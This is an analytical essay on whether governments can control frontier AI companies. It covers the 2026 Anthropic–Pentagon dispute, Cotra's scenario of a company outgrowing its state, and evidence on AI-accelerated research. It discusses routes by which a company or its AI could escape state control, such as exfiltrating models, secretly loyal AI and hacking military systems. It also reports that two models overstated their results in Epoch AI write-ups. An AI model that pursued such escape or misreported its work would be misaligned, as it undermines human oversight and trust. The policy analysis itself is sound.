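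A government can arrest the people who run a frontier AI company. They live at known addresses, and a wilful breach of the export laws can bring up to twenty years in prison. But prosecutors need evidence of a crime, and a second in command could take over the company. AI agents would also keep running after an arrest unless somebody turned them off.

Procurement is a weaker lever. A government can stop buying from a company and press its own contractors to do the same, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic earlier in 2026 when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The company loses revenue and standing but can survive if it has enough private customers, and the government loses whatever it was buying.

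### Why a company probably could not leave

An unhappy company might try to escape these levers by moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily prevent this without asking Congress. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it, because the government could still reach it if it kept using American cloud providers.

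Export law treats moving a controlled chip out of the country as an export even if nobody sells it. Smugglers do get chips past the authorities in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch. Any shipping firm, bank or adviser that helped would also be breaking the law.

The company could instead abandon its chips and start again. It would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and Washington could threaten to cut off those manufacturers' access to both. IEEPA would stop the company from moving its funds. Taking the models out would also be illegal, and a very capable model that appeared overseas without a long training run would reveal that the company had done so. Individuals could still leave with their own money and whatever they remembered, but Redwood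 doubts this would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

Most of this is convincing. In June the government acted on a much weaker legal theory than it would have for stopping a shipment of millions of chips. But Redwood makes an exception for a company already extremely far ahead of its competitors, which might be able to abandon its assets and still keep its position. The argument is therefore weakest for the kind of company most likely to become a rival power.

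If Redwood is right, an American company's threat to leave is mostly a bluff. Singh and Reuel take such threats more seriously, and both views can be right about different countries. In Singapore, for example, technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024, and the government cannot cut off a global company's chips or access to dollars.

Redwood also argues that blocking a company's exit is legally much easier than nationalising it. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress. The parts of the Defense Production Act that allowed the government to requisition property have expired. Congress could pass a new law, and might do so quickly in a severe enough crisis, but the company's most valuable people could still resign.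 Milder forms of control, such as compulsory oversight or a shareholding like the 10% the government took in the chipmaker Intel, are more likely.

### Soldiers, spies and lawful hackers

If a company ignored a court order, marshals would come to enforce it, and if the company's guards kept them out, soldiers could follow. American law generally keeps the army out of police work at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send troops when ordinary enforcement fails. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops. No AI company has a comparable force, and a company that tried to hire one would break the law long before the force became useful.

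States also have intelligence agencies, which can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers. Company staff who did the same would be committing crimes. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that states are the only attackers who can claim their hacking is legitimate. He grants that private companies have the money and expertise to build AI that governments cannot match. But governments have the most capable hacking teams, along with secret data and specialised tools. An AI system that uses these might hack better than a more intelligent one that lacks them, so governments could keep their lead in offence without having the best AI.

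Lohn offers this as a possibility, and parts of it have become less plausible since April 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If companies' models can find flaws quickly, a government's private stock of flaws is worth less. Lohn himself observes that faster discovery and repair would make hacking tools obsolete sooner, and that AI spreads expertise to people who lack it.

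A government's legal advantage over an AI company is more durable than its technical one. A government can ask a telephone company for help or order a cloud provider to hand over records, and the people who cooperate need not fear prison. A company that attacked its own government would have to act in secret, and any employee could report it. The government's legal authority would make such an attack much harder to organise, though it would not stop a vastly better AI system from breaking in.

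### Europe, China and everyone else

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict it or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

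This is a serious threat to a company that wants to make money. The Commission's powers are in some ways clearer than Washington's because a statute sets them out, but they are slower to use because the company has a right to reply before the Commission decides. They also depend on the company wanting European customers. If an American company refused to pay and left the European market, the Commission could do little about a model running in Virginia.

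Chinese officials face far fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to help with state intelligence work, and a company that objected could not expect the courts to side with it against the Communist Party.

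Most other governments have little leverage over AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and officials in allied countries lost access to them without warning. For those countries, the more pressing worry is what the US government can do to them through an American company.

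### Orbit, copies, dependence and courts

Police could not reach a data centre in orbit, but its owners would still live on Earth, and it would need a launch provider, a ground station in some country, and chips from the same few factories that supply everyone else. A company could evade its government more easily with a data centre abroad, though it would then answer to the host government. In both cases, cutting off the chip supply would work slowly, because a company that already had enough chips out of reach could use them for years.

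Copied models are harder to control. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a file of parameters can cross a border in minutes. The American government cannot recall a model that a Chinese company has published. British and American government evaluators tested one such model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step task in a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts, Woodward and Rogoyski report. In November the Commerce Department deleted the export-control entry for model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so officials would probably need another special letter to block the export of a particular model.

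Still, a copy of a model does little for the company that made it. Running the copy at scale takes many chips, and it stops improving without the people and computers behind it. Copies mainly weaken the government's control over everyone else who might misuse the model, and they make it harder for the company to stay ahead.

Economic dependence can make a lever too damaging for a government to use. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic was one of several suppliers, and its older models stayed available throughout. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all relied on one company's model, switching it off would hurt the government as well as the company.

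Courts offer companies limited protection in the first days of a dispute. Anthropic had good legal arguments but still lost its best products within hours, because disobeying the government risked prison. Courts matter more over months, since a company that was slowly becoming too strong to control could win an injunction against an order with a weak legal basis and keep growing during the case.

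Officials also disagree with one another. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, yet its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all. The rule is also open to challenge because the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it the power to restrict remote access, and Congress has not done so.

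### Noticing in time and being willing to act

A government can use these levers effectively only if it knows when they are needed. According to the government, a trusted partner of both sides brought officials the evidence about Fable in June. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. That evidence concerned a product already on sale, and officials would find it much harder to learn what a company's unreleased models could do, or how the company was using them, unless the company or an employee told them.

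Even a lever that always works can leave a lot of risk, because officials must first notice the danger and then decide to act. If they have a 60% chance of noticing in time and a 70% chance of acting once they notice, they would stop the company only 42% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a government that already has this many levers would probably gain more from better information than from another legal power.

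Whether officials would be willing to act is just as uncertain. Redwood expects nearly everyone in Washington to support blocking a company's departure, and compares it to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The announcement would be front-page news, and officials would have an obvious moment to act. A company that stays in California, pays its taxes and sells the government something it badly wants could grow too strong to control without officials ever having such a moment.

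## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed over two restrictions in a military contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that supplies the military. Several writers saw this as a struggle over who holds supreme power in the country. That overstates the 2026 dispute, but the problem they describe will become more serious if AI becomes as powerful as Anthropic expects.

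### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, a little more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

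These limits were written promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce on the department's systems, and it could not see what officials typed into Claude. At first, the department did not treat the limits as a danger. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Better models might be reliable enough to overcome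 the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

The Pentagon argued that it should decide how it used AI, within the law. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

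In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it. He accepted that the military makes military decisions but refused the demand.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out, and threatened criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. This was the most dangerous measure for the company. Noahpinion noted at the time that a strict version could have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and so from the computing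 it runs on.

The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying certain military systems, and Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

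Two days earlier, Michael had signed the four-page memo that justified the designation. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It also said the company had become hostile in the press and had wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later explained this last charge by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a good reason to find another supplier, because a commander should not have to wait for an executive to answer a call.

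### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. The Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

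Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. By then the Pentagon no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The copy on the department's systems is fixed, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon must test any new version before it replaces that copy. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to fail. Lin found no evidence for this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott.

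The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it declined to suspend that designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war to spare one company a financial loss, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed.

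The rulings can stand together because the statutes differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What the ruling does | Blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott | Lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts |

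Both courts are partly right about the technology. Anthropic had no off switch, but a developer does shape what a model will refuse to do before the customer receives it. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

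Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its request for a rehearing by the full court, filed on 13 October. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

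There is no public sign of a settlement. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to firms that build weapons. The restrictions in the court record are narrower.

Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a few weeks after the designation. On 1 December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved government cybersecurity teams on Amazon's US government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a large defence contractor that took part in an earlier trial, said one analyst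 using Mythos checked eight working systems in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months.

### Thompson's argument and Smith's

Ben Thompson's argument about the dispute does not depend on what the contract said. Gruber and Noahpinion quote enough of it to set out the steps:

1. International law depends in the end on power.
2. Some weapons are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
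3. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei himself has suggested.
4. A company that controls such AI, and insists on deciding how others use it, is building a power base that could rival the American military.
5. The United States will not tolerate an independent power of that kind.

Thompson concludes that the government will either destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position. He also makes the democratic argument that voters elected the president, not Amodei.

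Thompson grants that today's models do not rival the military, so his conclusion concerns future AI. The fourth step of his argument is the weakest. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions on its own product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This plainly was not insisting on "controlling the U.S. military", as Thompson describes it. A company with the only model of its kind would be in a very different position, because the Pentagon would have no other supplier to switch to.

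Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, reaches nearly the same conclusion by arguing that no state can do without a monopoly on force. He expects frontier AI to become a weapon of mass destruction, so he likens a company's demand for full control of it to demanding the right to own nuclear bombs. If one company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, he writes, its chief executive becomes "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies do, their chief executives become warlords, and every government answers to them. Smith expects states to try to seize control before this happens. He tells Anthropic to submit, because the only alternative he sees is to overthrow the state.

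Anthropic turned down the business, obeyed the law and sued, so in 2026, at least, a company had an alternative to Smith's choice between submission and revolt. It would be limited to those two options only if its AI were so strong that the courts no longer mattered to either side.

### Will states do this, can they, and should they?

Thompson and Smith conflate a prediction about what states will do with an assumption that states can do it and a judgement that they should.

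The dispute seems to fit the prediction fairly well. The American government threatened a company's existence over AI that was far less powerful than nuclear weapons, so it would presumably react more strongly to a real rival. But the threat was far harsher than what followed. The government never used the Defense Production Act, and Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei after the president said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Officials seem to have cared more about getting Claude on their own terms, and perhaps making a public example of Anthropic for other companies, than about destroying it.

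Whether a state can destroy a company depends on when it tries, and Thompson's own example works against his argument. The United States leaves North Korea alone because North Korea already has the bomb. If a company's AI became as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, the government might be too late to destroy the company. So the argument implies that a state has to act early, while it still has the physical and legal means to win and before anyone can be sure the company is dangerous. Acting that early means threatening companies that would never have become rivals.

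The claim that states *should* act this way needs its own argument. Smith provides one by pointing out that people depend on a government that can enforce its laws. That argument justifies stopping a private army or taking control of an AI system that could defeat the military, but not ruining a supplier that says no. Readers disagree sharply about Thompson's essay. Gruber takes it as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel, whom Gruber quotes, calls it a case for fascism.

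Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, gives the best reply to the claim that the state should act this way. In the passages Noahpinion quotes, he agrees that private firms probably should not set policy limits on the military and that the Pentagon probably should not have accepted them. But two administrations did accept them, and Ball thinks the sensible response was to cancel the contract and say why. The Pentagon instead threatened to end Anthropic's business unless it sold on the government's terms. Ball thinks that if the government can do this whenever it cites national security, private property means very little, and every firm that deals with the government has to live with the threat.

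The court record partly supports Ball. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and trade associations told Lin that contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen across their industry. Ball's fears about property now look overstated, since a court blocked the boycott within a month and Anthropic had a record stock market listing in November. He could fairly reply that a smaller company might not have survived that month.

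Nearly everyone in the argument would have accepted a simple cancellation of the contract. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who joined the same brief in support of Anthropic as Ball, accepts the Pentagon's right to refuse the contract but not its attempt to destroy the company. This is close to what Lin decided, and not very far from the position of the Pentagon's defenders. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank friendly to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not supply a vital system and keep control over its lawful uses.

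Cancelling the contract does not settle what the military should be allowed to do with AI. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues that this calls for new law. The Pentagon's formula, "all lawful uses", protects people only as well as the law does, and if Anthropic is right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, a great deal of mass surveillance may be lawful. A company's refusal does little to prevent such surveillance when the Pentagon can buy from another company, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. It would also meet Thompson's objection to Amodei, because elected representatives would have written it. Gruber noted in March that Congress was absent from the dispute.

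### Is refusing to sell a kind of force?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If that were true, the company would have held some of the state's power over force without owning weapons, so the charge is worth examining carefully.

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything, so it was not a veto. The military kept using Claude in Iran after the talks collapsed. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing Claude took time and effort, and perhaps meant some loss of quality,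 but that is usual when a customer changes suppliers.

Anthropic also did not defy an order, as a rival power would. Until 27 February, the government had made an offer backed by threats, which the company was legally free to refuse. An order under the Defense Production Act would have removed that freedom. If Anthropic had ignored such an order, lost in court and still kept Claude from the military, Hegseth's charge would have been fair.

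Refusal becomes more like force as the customer's alternatives disappear. If Anthropic had the only AI able to defend military networks against an enemy's AI, it could decide which wars the country fights, without soldiers, by choosing when to supply the next version. The Pentagon could keep running its old copy, which Anthropic could not switch off, but that copy would become less useful every month as the enemy's AI improved. Thompson and Smith are right to worry about a company in that position, but in February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei in person that the Pentagon had plenty of other companies to choose from.

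### Who gave way

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and the Pentagon kept its rule about lawful uses, so Anthropic lost its military business and the Pentagon lost Claude, at least for what Michael calls "war activities". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. No court has confirmed that figure, and the company could evidently afford the loss.

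In the same year that it refused a contract, Anthropic obeyed the June export order despite disagreeing with it. An ordinary company with strong views and good lawyers might have acted the same way.

One dispute over a contract cannot show how a stronger company would behave. Anthropic never tried to resist the state, and the government never used its strongest powers, so the dispute did not show which side would win if both used all the power they had. The outcome is also a poor guide to how other companies would act. One with fewer private customers might have signed on 27 February, and one whose owner wanted power might have hidden its objections and kept the contract.

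Most importantly, the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. It needed about half a year to move most of its classified work to other models, which it could do because those models were nearly as good. If Claude had been a year ahead of every other model in February, the Pentagon would have had to fight using a worse model, accept Anthropic's limits, or try to use the law to take Claude.

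## How a leading AI company could outgrow its government

The Pentagon could replace Claude in 2026 because other companies' models were nearly as good. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that one company could pull so far ahead of its rivals that its government would no longer have that choice. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures how capable and dangerous AI models are. Her short essay, written in June, leaves several of its conditions unstated.

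### From faster research to a government that cannot cope

Cotra starts with AI that helps to build better AI. Each new model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. If this loop is strong enough, it causes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability.

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones usually take more work. For the loop to keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of computing power, each doubling of all the research done so far must, roughly speaking, more than double the AI's ability to do research. Otherwise, progress slows down again.

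Cotra then considers how the loop would affect a company's lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If one of them is three months ahead and the others retrace its path, its lead equals three months of progress at the normal pace of research. If research runs at ten times that pace, the same three-month lead equals two and a half years of normal progress.

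For this to happen, the other companies have to stay three months behind, but they might close the gap by stealing the leader's model, hiring its staff, or buying access to its AI and using it for their own research. Even if they do none of these things, they will reach the leader's present level in three months. To turn its lead into lasting power, the leader would have to do so within that time, or use the time to stop everyone else.

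The government may also need the leading company's AI. Cotra compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI can find software flaws that no other system can, officials may need that AI to repair them in time. Noah Smith similarly wrote in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* that defenders against hacking probably need a model at least as good as the attacker's.

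That is convincing for software but less so for physical force. Soldiers can cut the power to a data centre without understanding what its computers are doing. So Cotra's argument holds only if something also keeps the government from using its physical and legal means of control. The AI might disable them, officials might notice the danger too late, or the country might depend on the company so heavily that shutting it down would be a disaster.

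A company that got this far could sell its best AI to the government or keep it. If it sold the AI, the police and the military would depend on one supplier, and they would be in much greater danger if the AI were secretly loyal to that supplier. If the company kept the AI, it could use it to develop weapons.

### Is AI research speeding up?

In *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated that AI agents working alone completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%).

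OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers who ran the main training stage for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

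A success rate of 46% is far from an intelligence explosion. If agents took over 46% of all research work and did it instantly, the other 54% would still take as long as before, so research would run only about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90% of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's September report likewise said that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they fill more of researchers' time. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold it back.

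The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview its staff for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the loop). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

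Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal makes the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

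The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one model on the chart, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez estimates in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that allowing for this lowers the figure to about 1.4. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. But METR said that evidence it could not publish made it take the doubling more seriously. Anthropic has since stated in a stock market filing that it has crossed its own warning threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

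Rodriguez mentions another finding that bears more directly on Cotra's argument. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when one compares its models with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its competitors had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Either way, a company can double its own pace without pulling away from its competitors, as Cotra's scenario requires.

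In October, Google DeepMind reported that its index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, according to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than three quarters of the code, but people still had to work on about 88% of the changes. DeepMind's new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

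At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the company was progressing faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. His explanation differs from the October report's, but both could be true. Google had released more models by then, and a 30% rise that fails a significance test may be a real speed-up that is too small or too recent to detect. But the October report is backed by figures, and an executive promoting new products has an obvious reason to prefer the more exciting explanation.

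Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can come up with ideas for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether AI can invent such a method.

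AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies, by a factor of roughly one and a half to two at Anthropic and perhaps less elsewhere. At twice the normal pace, a three-month lead amounts to six months of progress at the normal pace. The Pentagon could work with a model six months behind the best. A company with a fourteenth of the American military budget, roughly Anthropic's position, would need force fourteen times as effective per dollar to reach even odds in the ratio formula. Half a year of extra progress is very unlikely to provide that.

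However, the speed-up may grow beyond a factor of two. METR found nothing that would clearly stop it from growing over the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and is not confident. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that they expected full recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. They know more than outsiders, but full recursive self-improvement has never happened before.

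### Keeping the strongest AI inside the company

Cotra thinks a company could keep its most advanced AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. Forethought warns that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that excels at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

Companies already have better models than the ones they have released. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration in progress is visible only if you count these internal models. An official who judged Anthropic by its products alone would have underestimated how good its AI was and how quickly it was improving.

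On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public is in no immediate danger and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies nevertheless now plan to switch to those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027.

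Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency judged that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much online finance, according to Bloomingbit's summary of a Financial Times report.

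People used to expect such discoveries from intelligence agencies. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics found it independently a few years later, and the British work stayed secret until 1997. The NSA also knew in the 1970s about a powerful method of attacking ciphers that academics didn't publish until around 1990. In 2026 two private companies apparently found the weaknesses first, though an agency that had already found them would have had good reason to keep them secret.

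A company with ambitions to rival the state could have gained a great deal by keeping the discovery secret. Depending on the weakness, it might have been able to read private messages or forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that software comes from a trusted source. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government before anyone else, as law-abiding companies would, but the government learned of the discovery because they chose to report it.

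The episode also counts against a single runaway leader. If two companies find weaknesses of this kind at about the same time, neither is far ahead, and either could have exposed the other's secret. The danger Cotra describes would be greater if only one company had found the weaknesses.

Weapons that need factories would be much harder to keep secret than mathematics. An AI system might design an excellent missile, but somebody would still have to obtain explosives, machine the parts and find somewhere to test it. AI companies own no arms factories, and suppliers and neighbours would notice if they started to build them. Hacking tools need no factory, so they are the most plausible weapon for a company trying to arm itself in secret. With good enough tools, it might disable the military's weapons or take control of them without building its own.

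Secrecy also costs money. Anthropic already makes an operating loss, even though it sells its models as widely as it can. If it kept its best AI off the market, it would lose customers to competitors and still have to pay for computing. It might be able to afford this for a few months, especially if the AI could earn money in other ways, such as trading shares. To continue for years, it would need very patient investors, and they would want to know what they were funding. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would prevent them from keeping their best AI to themselves.

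### Vendor dependence and the example of Starlink

Vendor dependence is a government's reliance on a supplier that can withdraw or alter what it supplies. The best-known recent case is Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian forces began using Starlink days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and it soon carried much of their communication at the front, including video from drones.

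In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage there, and he refused because he feared that the attack would escalate the war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off a working connection, then corrected this to say that Starlink had not been active there. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

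Even on the account most favourable to Musk, he decided, as a private citizen of another country, whether Ukraine's army could carry out a particular attack. He did this without any weapons, and Ukraine could do very little about it because no other company could provide a comparable service. This was much closer to a real veto than Anthropic's refusal in February 2026.

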